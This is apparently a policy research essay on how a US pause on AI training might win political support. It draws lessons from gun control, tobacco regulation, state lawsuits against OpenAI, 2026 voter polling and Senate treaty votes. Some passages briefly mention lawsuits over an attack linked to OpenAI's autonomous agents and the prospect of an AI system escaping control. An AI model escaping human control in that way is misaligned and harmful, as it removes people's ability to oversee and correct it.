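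The NRA also gave people reasons to join that had nothing to do with Congress, including shooting clubs, safety courses and, for many years, access to cheap surplus army rifles. It could then ask millions of people who already thought of themselves as gun owners to write to their representatives. These gun owners blocked or weakened gun bills this way from the 1930s on, decades before the NRA aligned with a political party.

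The NRA's alliance with the Republicans came later. Hardliners took over the organization in 1977, and in 1980 it made its first presidential endorsement, of Ronald Reagan. As a Republican ally, it could win new laws as well as stop them. Congress loosened the rules on gun sales in 1986 and protected gun makers from most lawsuits in 2005. Many Democrats also voted for both laws, so the NRA did not immediately lose its Democratic support by siding with the Republicans.

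Gun control also had a party's support. Democrats have mostly backed it since the 1990s, and their presidents have campaigned for it. But Kristin Goss's *Disarmed* (2006) argues that it lacked a movement. Gun control groups struggled to find steady funding, and they presented gun violence as a crime problem for experts to solve, which gave ordinary supporters little to do. They also pursued sweeping national laws, such as a handgun ban, instead of starting with smaller state and local campaigns that would have given volunteers something to win and a reason to stay.

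So each side had one party's support, but the side with intense voters benefited much more from it. Republican senators knew that gun owners would vote against them in a primary for supporting gun control, while few Democrats had reason to fear gun control supporters. This comparison is a little unfair to gun control supporters, because their opponents usually only had to block changes. Campaigners for an AI pause would have the same disadvantage.

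Goss's criticism also fits the pause campaign well. A pause is a sweeping national demand made mostly by experts, and a volunteer in Ohio can't win a small part of it locally. The most she can do there is help stop a data center, which partly explains why opposition to data centers is so energetic.

### When gun control passed

Congress has passed gun control several times since the NRA chose a party. In May 1994 the House voted 216–214 to ban many semi-automatic "assault weapons", with 38 Republicans in favor and 77 Democrats against. The ban became law that September as part of a large crime bill. The ban's sponsors had to let people keep the weapons they already owned, and they agreed that the ban would expire after ten years.

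Because of that limit, the ban expired in September 2004. In March the Senate had voted 52–47 to extend it, as an amendment to a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits. The NRA had supported the bill, but then asked senators to vote against it, and it failed 8–90. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension but did little to get one. The next year, Congress passed the lawsuit protection without extending the ban.

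A pause for a set time would have the same weakness. Its supporters would have to win a second vote to extend it, and by then the industry would have had years to prepare. If the pause instead lasted until certain conditions were met, its opponents would have to win a vote to end it sooner, as long as the law didn't let officials friendly to the industry decide that the conditions had been met.

The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 is more encouraging. A month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the Senate passed it 65–33 with 15 Republican votes, and the House passed it 234–193 with 14. The law added checks on juvenile records for buyers under 21, banned more people convicted of domestic violence from having guns, and made it a federal crime to buy a gun for someone barred from having one. It also paid for mental health care, school safety and state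 programs, including "red flag" laws that let courts take guns from people they find dangerous.

The Act did not ban any type of weapon or require checks on all private sales, the measure that 90% had supported, and most gun owners would never notice its effects. The NRA opposed it anyway, but scandals and a failed bankruptcy filing had weakened the group by then. Gun control also had something closer to a movement behind it, including Moms Demand Action, which was founded the day after the Sandy Hook shooting and had chapters in every state.

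The 15 Republican senators also fit the theory of single-minded voters. Four were retiring that year, and only two, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Todd Young of Indiana, were about to face voters. Bouton and colleagues had found that Republicans' votes on guns did not change as elections approached, probably because Republicans rarely had a reason to vote against gun owners at any point in their terms. A pause campaign seeking support from Republican senators could reasonably start with those who are retiring or have just won.

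### How much AI mattered to voters in 2026

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. Just before the midterms, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected two of the lowest figures in *Was this the AI election?* In an October New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% called AI or data centers the most important one in deciding their vote, against 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

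*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) has the best evidence on why. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. Many voters will evidently say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes it did.

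| Poll | What voters were answering | Share choosing AI or data centers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% | Mills |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
| TrueDot | Most important of 15 issues in their vote | 3% | Lundry |
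| AP Voter Poll | Whether data centers were "crucial" | About 25% | Lundry |
| TrueDot, first half | How much data centers influenced their vote | 57% | Lundry |
| TrueDot, second half | Whether they did, then how much | 33% | Lundry |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% | Lundry |

The low figures come from questions that allowed one answer, so voters could choose AI only over everything else that mattered to them. NBC's exit poll let voters credit several factors, and 90% called government corruption crucial or major, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five crucial or major.

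Some people who cared about data centers may also have answered "the economy." TrueDot found that the most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills (23%), ahead of harm from AI itself (15%). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) plausibly argues that anger about data centers added to the wider anger about prices.

Campaigns acted as if the issue moved some votes. An NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups in both parties had spent more than $45 million by early September on ads mentioning data centers. A Montana ad showed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. But strategists can misjudge voters, and Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. The ads could still have helped, because candidates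 in difficult races might have been more willing to run them.

How opponents voted is the best evidence that most of this opposition was not intense. Lundry reports that 62% of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their community. Those Republicans still voted mostly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Similarly, many gun owners told pollsters they favored background checks but kept voting for senators who blocked them.

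Opposition to data centers held up better at the ballot box than support for background checks had. Across 47 local measures (Gage counts 41), Lundry found that the side favoring restrictions won 73% of all votes cast. It averaged 81% when voters decided directly whether they wanted data centers, but only 51% on procedural rules that were not explicitly about them. A pause would depend on similar procedures, such as licenses and limits on computing power, which may not excite voters.

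### Which side might have intense voters

Brad Carson, who leads the Public First super PAC network, argues that an issue's low ranking among voters' concerns need not matter, because politics is "about stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the ..." Gun politics supports his argument. In Gallup's surveys from 2017, fewer than 2% of Americans named gun control as the country's most important problem, a smaller share than Reuters/Ipsos found for AI in 2026.

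If 3% of a state's voters cared most about AI and half of them switched candidates over it, all in the same direction, the margin would move by 3 points, enough to decide a close Senate race. If only 0.5% cared most about AI, the same rate of switching would move the margin by half a point. If most of those voters already supported the candidate who promised restraint, the margin would hardly move. A minority is intense when its members would abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred because of the issue, and none of the polls asked whether people would do that.

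In the AI debate, the side that wants restraint is more likely to have voters who fight as hard as gun owners do. Gun owners fight hard because they fear losing something they own. A pause would leave today's AI systems running, so their users would lose only improvements they had never seen. The firmest opponents of a pause are companies and investors, who have a lot of money but few votes. The other side includes people with something personal at stake, such as parents who blame a chatbot for harming their child and workers who expect to be replaced. In a webinar that Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, described the fear he had heard from young union members in Michigan.

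AI may therefore resemble the environment more than guns, with committed voters on only one side. That advantage is modest, since environmentalists changed Republican senators' votes by only a point or two, and it might not last. Technology stocks fell sharply after the midterms because investors feared slower data center construction, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). A full pause would probably hurt retirement savings much more than that drop did. Construction workers could lose jobs, and seriously ill people who expect AI to find a cure could become the most sympathetic opponents of a pause.

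Voters who want restraint on AI also have different goals, as Leicht points out. The NRA avoided this problem because nearly everything it asked for protected gun ownership. Pause campaigners would have to persuade people with separate grievances that AI training is behind all of them, and Lacombe's history of the NRA suggests that building this kind of shared identity takes decades.

Campaigners would also need these voters in the right states. A few thousand committed people in Alaska or Maine could worry a senator who would otherwise ignore them, while the same number in San Francisco would only reinforce senators who already favor regulation. Because of the filibuster, campaigners have to build support in states that elect Republicans, where a Democratic label would make recruiting harder.

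## How tobacco was regulated despite a party split

Opponents of smoking lost a Senate vote with 57 of the 60 votes they needed, but by 2009 they had won most of what they wanted. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Midway through this decline, tobacco companies began donating mostly to Republicans. Pause campaigners can take this as evidence that a cause can succeed despite a party split, although tobacco control never stopped companies from making cigarettes.

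### Protection from both parties

In January 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry released a report in which ten outside scientists concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 1965, Congress required a mild warning label and barred states from demanding a stronger one. It banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971, but exempted tobacco from new laws on drugs (1970), consumer products (1972) and toxic chemicals (1976).

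Legislators from tobacco-growing states arranged much of this protection, and many of them were Democrats. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Studies Find Record Tobacco Industry Giving to Congress* (1996) lists the House members who took the most tobacco money between 1986 and 1995. Four of the top five recipients from tobacco states were Democrats, as were all of the top five from other states. In 1995 the House voted 223–199 to keep tobacco subsidies. Members who voted to keep them had received 4.5 times as much tobacco money that year as those who didn't, though some represented tobacco farmers and probably would have voted the same way without the money.

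Tobacco companies gave more to Republicans after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in February 1994 that it might regulate tobacco and President Clinton proposed limits on marketing to children the following year. They gave the party $546,224 in 1993 and $2.3 million in 1995, about 80% of the industry's "soft money" that year (donations to parties, which then had no legal limit). By September 1996 they had given Republicans $3.9 million, twice as much as in the whole 1992 election cycle, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. The Republican share was still 80% in 2001–02, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

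Tobacco companies seem to have favored Republicans because a Democratic administration was threatening them, not just because Republicans had recently won Congress. In California, the companies gave Republicans 81% of their contributions in 1997–98, even though Democrats controlled both houses of the legislature.

### The first lawsuits and the McCain bill

Smokers had been suing tobacco companies since the 1950s and had almost always lost, because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. In May 1994 Mississippi's Democratic attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers, arguing that taxpayers had not chosen to smoke. The state's Republican governor, Kirk Fordice, went to court to stop him and failed.

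The first five states to sue all had Democratic attorneys general. Republicans in Arizona and Kansas joined in August 1996, and by 1998 more than 40 states had sued.

The suits also exposed what the companies had known. In April 1994 seven tobacco executives told a House committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were quoting a leaked 1963 memo in which one company's top lawyer called nicotine an addictive drug. State lawyers, especially Minnesota's, then forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages of documents. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, began settling with states in 1996. A year later it admitted that smoking causes cancer and gave the states documents to use against its rivals.

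In June 1997 the main tobacco companies offered to pay $368 billion over 25 years and limit their marketing in return for protection from lawsuits, which only Congress could grant. Senator John McCain's bill to carry out the deal raised the payment to $516 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Back to Court Cases on Tobacco*. An early version capped the companies' lawsuit payments at $6.5 billion a year, as Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459* shows, but senators removed the companies' legal protection.

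The companies then turned against the bill and spent $40 million on advertisements calling it an unfair tax, according to CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote*. Time magazine reported that conservative senators passed around a poll, partly funded by the industry, in which voters rejected the bill by 57% to 34%.

On June 17, 1998, the Senate voted 57–42 to end debate on a tobacco bill, three short of the 60 votes needed. According to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*, only two Democrats voted no, both from tobacco states. At least 14 Republicans must therefore have voted yes. Democrats accused Republicans of serving the tobacco industry and planned to campaign on that accusation.

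The party split may even have helped the bill among Democrats, a party in which tobacco once had many allies. The bill won about 43 of the 45 Democrats and 14 of the 55 Republicans. The Senate that convenes in January 2027 will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, so the same shares would give a pause about 54 Democratic and 11 Republican votes. That would be enough to end a filibuster but two votes short of overriding a veto. Nothing suggests that a pause has nearly that much support, but a quarter of Republican senators voted for the tobacco bill while their party's donors were spending millions to defeat it.

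### The settlement of 1998

Five months after the bill failed, the attorneys general of 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. Alabama's Republican attorney general, Bill Pryor, signed even though he had criticized the other states' lawsuits.

The tobacco companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion, finance a $1.5 billion anti-smoking campaign, stop advertising aimed at young people, open secret documents and disband their trade groups, according to *Master Settlement Agreement*, from the California Attorney General's Office. The American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* explains that the states gave up their claims for health costs, but smokers could still sue for their own injuries. By 2021, the states had received more than $126 billion, according to Hering's *Tobacco*, a chapter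 published that year by the attorneys general's national association.

The settlement avoided two of the obstacles that a pause law would face. It didn't need 60 votes in the Senate, because attorneys general can sue under existing state law. And because the companies signed a court-enforceable contract, no later Congress or president could simply repeal it. It has lasted through five changes of party in the White House. The states also have a reason to defend it, because the companies must keep paying them indefinitely.

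But those payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so every state benefits financially when people keep smoking. Smokers also covered much of the cost, since the biggest companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack within days. A settlement that took a share of AI companies' revenue would make states depend on the industry's growth, so pause campaigners should prefer limits on conduct to annual payments.

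Litigation was slow even when it succeeded. The federal government sued the companies for racketeering in 1999, and a judge ruled against them in 2006, relying on documents from the state suits. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022) reports that the companies appealed for 11 more years before they began publishing the corrections the judge had ordered.

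### Smoking bans, taxes and the 2009 law

Cities and states restricted where people could smoke. San Luis Obispo, California, banned smoking in bars and restaurants in 1990, and heavily Republican Utah banned it in restaurants starting in 1995. Campaigns for these bans gave volunteers local goals they could win, which gun control groups had lacked. The tobacco industry responded by persuading many state legislatures to forbid local rules stricter than the state's. Nearly every state has also raised its cigarette tax since 2000, and in 2009 Congress raised the federal tax to $1.01 a pack to pay for children's health insurance.

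The FDA issued rules on cigarettes in 1996, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that existing law did not let it regulate tobacco, so the agency needed new powers from Congress. The House voted 326–102 to grant them in July 2008, but President George W. Bush's administration threatened a veto and the Senate never voted on the bill. After Barack Obama took office, the Senate passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act 79–17 in June 2009, and the House approved it 307–97. At least half of the Republican senators and more than 50 House Republicans must have voted for it.

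That same month, only eight House Republicans voted for the Waxman-Markey carbon cap. Henry Waxman was the lead sponsor of both bills, so Republicans were evidently willing to support a bill from a prominent liberal if they could accept its contents. The tobacco law put a much smaller burden on the economy, and 45 years of research supported it. Tobacco farmers were also less of an obstacle by then, because Congress had paid about $10 billion in 2004 to end the quota system that many of them depended on.

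Philip Morris, which sold about half of the country's cigarettes, supported the law. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it hard for them to win customers from the leading brand. The law let existing cigarettes stay on the market but required FDA permission for most products introduced after February 2007. AI licensing could work similarly, with current models staying available and stronger ones needing approval.

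Congress protected the industry's core business by forbidding the FDA from banning all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. The agency may order lower nicotine levels, but it didn't propose a limit until January 2025. It also had no authority over most e-cigarettes until 2016, after millions of teenagers had already tried them. A pause law that defined AI systems too narrowly could similarly fail to cover a new kind of system.

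The tobacco bill had cross-party majority support in the House in 2008 but became law only when Democrats held the presidency, so it is not evidence that campaigners can succeed without a party's support. Lawsuits had also made regulation more attractive to a tobacco company that wanted a predictable business.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida, under Republican attorney general James Uthmeier, was the first state to sue OpenAI. Uthmeier's office began investigating the company after a shooting at Florida State University (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Florida lawsuit accuses OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman of endangering children*, 2026). The suit, announced on June 1, accuses OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against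 OpenAI*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier then asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. The order would apply to only one company, but it is closer to a pause than anything in the three main bills in Congress. Uthmeier is a Republican, and he made the request two weeks after Trump had called the danger a hoax. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

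Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). California and Oregon, which have Democratic attorneys general, followed in mid-November. At least 11 states have sued, eight with Republican attorneys general and three with Democratic ones. Only five states sued the tobacco companies in the first year and a half, and none of those had a Republican attorney general.

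The lawsuits evidently cross party lines, though the count may exaggerate how many officials reached this view on their own. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. Republican and Democratic attorneys general have also mostly sued separately, whereas 42 states took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta over harm to children.

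Most of the claims are about chatbots. The October suits accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while it encouraged suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Oregon wants at least $2 billion and stronger safeguards for teenagers, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI could settle such claims by adding age checks and parental controls, and keep training stronger models.

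Some of the suits also address the dangers that pause campaigners care about. The October complaints cite the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California accuses the company of developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). If judges let those claims proceed, state lawyers could demand records of what OpenAI's staff knew about its agents before the attack.

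Such documents would probably shock the public less than the tobacco papers did, because tobacco executives denied the danger of smoking for decades, while the heads of the leading AI labs describe the dangers of AI in public. But internal records could show whether a company ignored its own tests, which would matter to a jury and perhaps to Republican senators who distrust the industry.

### What this route could do for a pause

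AI campaigners, like opponents of smoking, also benefit from a divided industry. Anthropic funds candidates who want stricter rules, while OpenAI's president funds their opponents. A company that expects to comply easily may support regulation that burdens its rivals, as Philip Morris did. But the law Philip Morris supported guaranteed that it could keep selling cigarettes. An AI company might accept a license requirement that let it keep operating, but a pause would stop its own research too.

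Lawsuits could also push AI companies to ask Congress for a national law, as tobacco companies did in 1997. OpenAI responded to the October suits by calling for policies that cover the whole industry. In return, it would probably want protection from state suits and state laws, and the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 suggests that could be hard to get. Campaigners would have to decide whether limits on AI training were worth giving up those suits. The McCain bill failed partly because senators removed the tobacco companies' legal protection while keeping the limits on them.

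Courts are also better at dealing with harm that has already happened. Moore could show a judge Mississippi's hospital bills, and parents can describe what a chatbot told their child. There is no such evidence of damage from an AI system that has not yet escaped control, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A judge can sometimes prohibit conduct before it causes injury, but would probably demand strong evidence before stopping a company's main research based on a forecast.

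Tobacco control also worked gradually. Every smoker who quit was better off, even if millions of others kept smoking, and a city that banned smoking in restaurants protected its own waiters even if other cities did not. But a state that banned AI training would give its residents little protection if developers moved the work to Texas. The order Florida is seeking would bind only OpenAI, so Google and Anthropic could continue. If enough large states won similar orders against every leading US developer, they might come close to imposing a national pause, but no state court could enforce a pause against developers in China.

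## Getting a treaty through a divided Senate

A US pause would not bind Chinese developers, so many proposals depend on an agreement with China's government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes such an agreement, proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing power anyone could use to train a model and banned research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using today's AI. Because the two governments don't trust each other, they would track AI chips and check what the chips were running. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

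Under the Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a united opposition party can block any treaty, even after a heavy election loss.

### The votes a treaty would need

A treaty, like a veto override, would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That would take 11 of the 44 Republicans in the new Senate if every Democrat voted for it, or 21 if Democrats split as they did over the carbon cap in 2009. The 11 would become 12 in the unlikely event that Alaska's Dan Sullivan kept his seat. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate race* (Hanson, 2026) reports that he had not conceded by November 18 and that a Justice Department appeal over the race was pending. Abolishing the filibuster would not help, because the Constitution sets the two-thirds requirement.

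A treaty would probably not be enough by itself. When the Senate approved a treaty on refrigerants in 2022, it declared that the treaty had no force in US courts without a separate law. Senators would likely attach the same declaration to a pause treaty, so campaigners would also need Congress to pass an ordinary bill requiring US companies to comply with the pause.

The Law of the Sea treaty shows how few opponents can block a treaty. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1994, and Hathaway (2008) blamed a "small but determined" opposition for the long delay that followed. In July 2012, after 34 Republican senators had come out against the treaty, supporters gave up on holding a vote that year. The Senate still hasn't approved it.

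### Six votes since 1988

The table compares six votes on arms control and environmental treaties. The shares for the arms treaties match those in *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), and the vote on the Kigali Amendment, which covers refrigerants, is in the Congressional Record (2022). The last column multiplies each share of Republican support by 44, the number of Republicans in the new Senate.

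| Agreement | President who sought approval | Senate vote | Republicans in favor | Same share of 44 (11 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1988 | Reagan (R) | 83–0 | All who voted | 44 |
| INF Treaty on nuclear missiles, 1988 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 42 of 46 | 40 |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | George H. W. Bush (R) | Unanimous, no roll call | All | 44 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 4 of 54 | 3 |
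| New START on nuclear weapons, 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 13 of 39 | 15 |
| Kigali Amendment on refrigerants, 2022 | Biden (D) | 69–27 | 21 of 48 | 19 |

A treaty would pass in the new Senate if Democrats stayed united and it won the same share of Republicans as New START or Kigali did. If Democrats split as they did in 2009, even Kigali's share of Republicans would leave it two votes short. At least ten of the 21 Republicans who backed Kigali will have left the Senate by January 2027, including Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins. John Thune, the current Republican leader, voted against Kigali, as did Josh Hawley, one of the Republicans most worried about AI.

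Republican presidents submitted the three treaties that Republicans supported almost unanimously, but all three votes took place by 1992, when the parties were less polarized. The table alone can't show whether the president's party or the date mattered more. A seventh vote, in 2003, helps separate the two. The Senate unanimously approved SORT, a treaty with Russia that George W. Bush had signed. Seven years later, a Democratic president submitted New START, a similar treaty, and two-thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed it.

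The majority party's control of the calendar can matter too. Republicans ran the Senate in 1999 and scheduled the test ban treaty vote with less than two weeks' notice. Just before the vote, 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay. The treaty failed, and Bower (2008) notes that people considered this the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. A Democratic majority could at least choose when to vote on a pause treaty, and wait if it lacked the votes.

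Presidents often avoid a vote they expect to lose. Jimmy Carter withdrew the SALT II arms treaty in January 1980, and Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol after the Senate's 95–0 warning. George W. Bush's Republican administration signed the World Health Organization's tobacco convention in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate, even though the Senate easily passed strict tobacco regulation in 2009. Senators may accept limits in a US law more readily than the same limits in a treaty.

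### Why hawks pay less

People often say that only Richard Nixon could go to China, meaning that a known anticommunist could make peace with a communist government without looking weak. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz think that a Democrat could have gone too, but that "his ticket would have been more expensive."

They explain this with a model of what senators can learn from a president's decision to sign. The president knows whether the other country is likely to keep its promises, but most senators don't. A hawk, who cares a lot about military strength, would sign an arms treaty only if he thought the other side would comply, so senators can infer from his signature that the deal is safe. A dove wants fewer weapons anyway and might sign even if he expected cheating.

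Suppose a senator thinks there is a 60% chance that China would comply with a treaty. If the president is a hawk who signs only safe deals, she can raise her estimate to nearly 100% when he signs. If he is a dove who would have signed regardless, her estimate stays at 60%.

A dovish president can get around this problem by winning over an *endorser*, a senator who knows the subject and is more hawkish than most colleagues. The endorser can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can trust the endorsement even if they know the president made concessions to get it, because an endorser who thought the deal was unsafe would have demanded more. Kreps and colleagues call the extra concessions a dove has to make a *ratification premium*.

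Nixon conceded almost nothing to win support for his 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union. To get the Joint Chiefs of Staff to back them, he promised to build new submarines and bombers, which Henry Kissinger said Nixon was "determined to do anyway". The Senate approved both agreements 88–2.

Carter had promised in his inaugural address to work toward eliminating nuclear weapons. He was counting on Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, to endorse SALT II, but Nunn wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and Carter had asked for 3%. Carter resisted for months before announcing about 4% on December 12, 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and after that more defense spending could not have saved the treaty. One historian of the debate thinks it would have passed in August 1979.

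Obama conceded even more to win Senate approval of New START. Although he wanted a world without nuclear weapons, he promised $80 billion to modernize the country's arsenal when he submitted the treaty, and raised that to $85 billion over ten years after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterms. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Republican he had courted in at least thirty exchanges, still opposed the treaty. Obama kept the funding offer in place and won over Bob Corker of Tennessee, while Republican former secretaries of state endorsed the treaty in a newspaper.

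In the model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like one who is sincerely more hawkish. Polarization therefore raises the premium for Democrats even if no senator's view of the other country changes.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz warn that their argument may not apply to every subject. Few interest groups care about missile limits, so a president may need to satisfy only one or two senators. Chipmakers, cloud companies and investors would lobby on an AI treaty, and each might want a concession. More money for submarines would not weaken a pause, but some other obvious concessions would, such as exempting the Pentagon's own AI training. A Democratic president would need an endorser whom nobody suspects of being soft on China, perhaps someone like Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict chip sales to China.

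### Industry support and verification

The Kigali Amendment commits countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* (2022) reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote for it and hinted that it would count the vote in its annual ratings of them. An industry study had predicted 33,000 more manufacturing jobs by 2027. Manufacturers also had reason to fear rejection, because the Montreal Protocol, which Kigali amends, bans trade in these chemicals with countries that stay out.

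Negotiators could copy that ban by denying AI chips to countries that refuse to join a pause. This would put pressure on countries that import chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design the best ones. Chipmakers would also lose more from a pause than they would gain from exclusive access to the countries that joined it.

Republicans also got a concession on China. Before the vote, the Senate added an amendment stating that China is not a developing country and instructing the secretary of state to propose that the treaty stop treating it as one. Senator Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, credited the amendment to two Republicans, Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan. Both then voted against the treaty, though the amendment may have reassured other Republicans.

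Verification has been less decisive than arms control experts might expect. The INF Treaty let each side inspect the other's missile sites, which helped Reagan persuade conservatives who assumed the Soviets would cheat. Doubts about detecting small explosions hurt the test ban. But SORT had no inspections of its own, and the Democrat John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered." The Senate still approved it unanimously because relations with Russia were good and senators trusted Bush to be tough. New START included a new inspection system, which gave its critics more to examine.

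An AI treaty could hardly work without inspections, and they might be one-sided. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, so China does most of the inspecting. Many senators would find Chinese monitoring of American data centers harder to accept than the pause itself. Negotiators might have to rely on devices attached to the chips or on inspectors from other countries.

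### Ways around the two-thirds vote

Treaties have made up less than 7% of US international agreements since the World War II era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Presidents make the rest without needing 67 Senate votes.

| Route | Votes in Congress | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators, plus a law to carry it out | Give notice and wait, often six months or a year |
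| Agreement approved by both chambers | House majority and, with the filibuster, 60 senators | Probably by giving notice, though lawyers disagree |
| President's own agreement | None | Give notice or simply stop complying |
| Parallel national laws | House majority and 60 senators | Stop enforcing the US law |

Nixon used the second route for one of his two 1972 agreements, a five-year limit on missile launchers, which the House passed 329–7. For a pause, this route would require votes from four Republican senators instead of 11. Congress can also promise in advance to vote on an agreement without a filibuster, as it has often done for trade deals, but the law making that promise would need 60 votes. Some legal scholars argue that the most important agreements have to be treaties, and courts have avoided deciding whether they do.

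An agreement the president makes alone is the quickest option and the weakest. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, and Trump left it twice. Such an agreement also gives the president no new power over private companies, so he could stop AI training only under existing laws. If the pause covered military AI, a 1961 law might also be an obstacle, because it forbids presidents to limit US armaments significantly without a treaty or an act of Congress.

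The United States and China could each pass a pause into national law without signing an agreement. Congress could make the US limits apply only while the president certified that China had similar ones. Something similar happened with SALT II, which the Senate never approved. Both superpowers stayed within most of its limits for years, until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The United States also began phasing down hydrofluorocarbons under a law that Trump signed in 2020, almost two years before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment. But parallel laws would not let either country inspect the other. Satellites could count missile silos, but a secret training run could look like any other work in a data center.

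### How presidents leave treaties

Winning 67 Senate votes for a treaty does little to stop a president from withdrawing from it later. The Constitution has no provision for leaving a treaty. Nineteenth-century presidents often asked Congress or the Senate first, according to Brookings' *Congress's control over treaty exit*, but modern presidents usually don't. In *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) recount how Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan and George W. Bush left one of Nixon's 1972 treaties. Members of Congress sued both times, and the courts declined to rule on who was right.

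Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. In January 2026 he announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, which every senator had accepted in 1992. New START expired the following month. These are three of the five treaties in the table that the Senate approved. The other two, on ozone and refrigerants, are still in force for the United States and have support from the companies they regulate.

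*Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (Sokol, 2026) describes a law Congress passed to bar presidents from leaving NATO on their own. It appears to be the first such ban on leaving a treaty, and no court has tested it. Senators could write a similar rule for a pause treaty, but a president determined to leave might ignore it while the lawsuits continued.

Negotiators can at least slow a withdrawal by requiring notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START, the US–Soviet arms treaty of 1991, perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START ran for 15 years, and either side could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. In an AI treaty, six months would give the other government time to respond, but it would also give AI companies time to prepare their next training runs.

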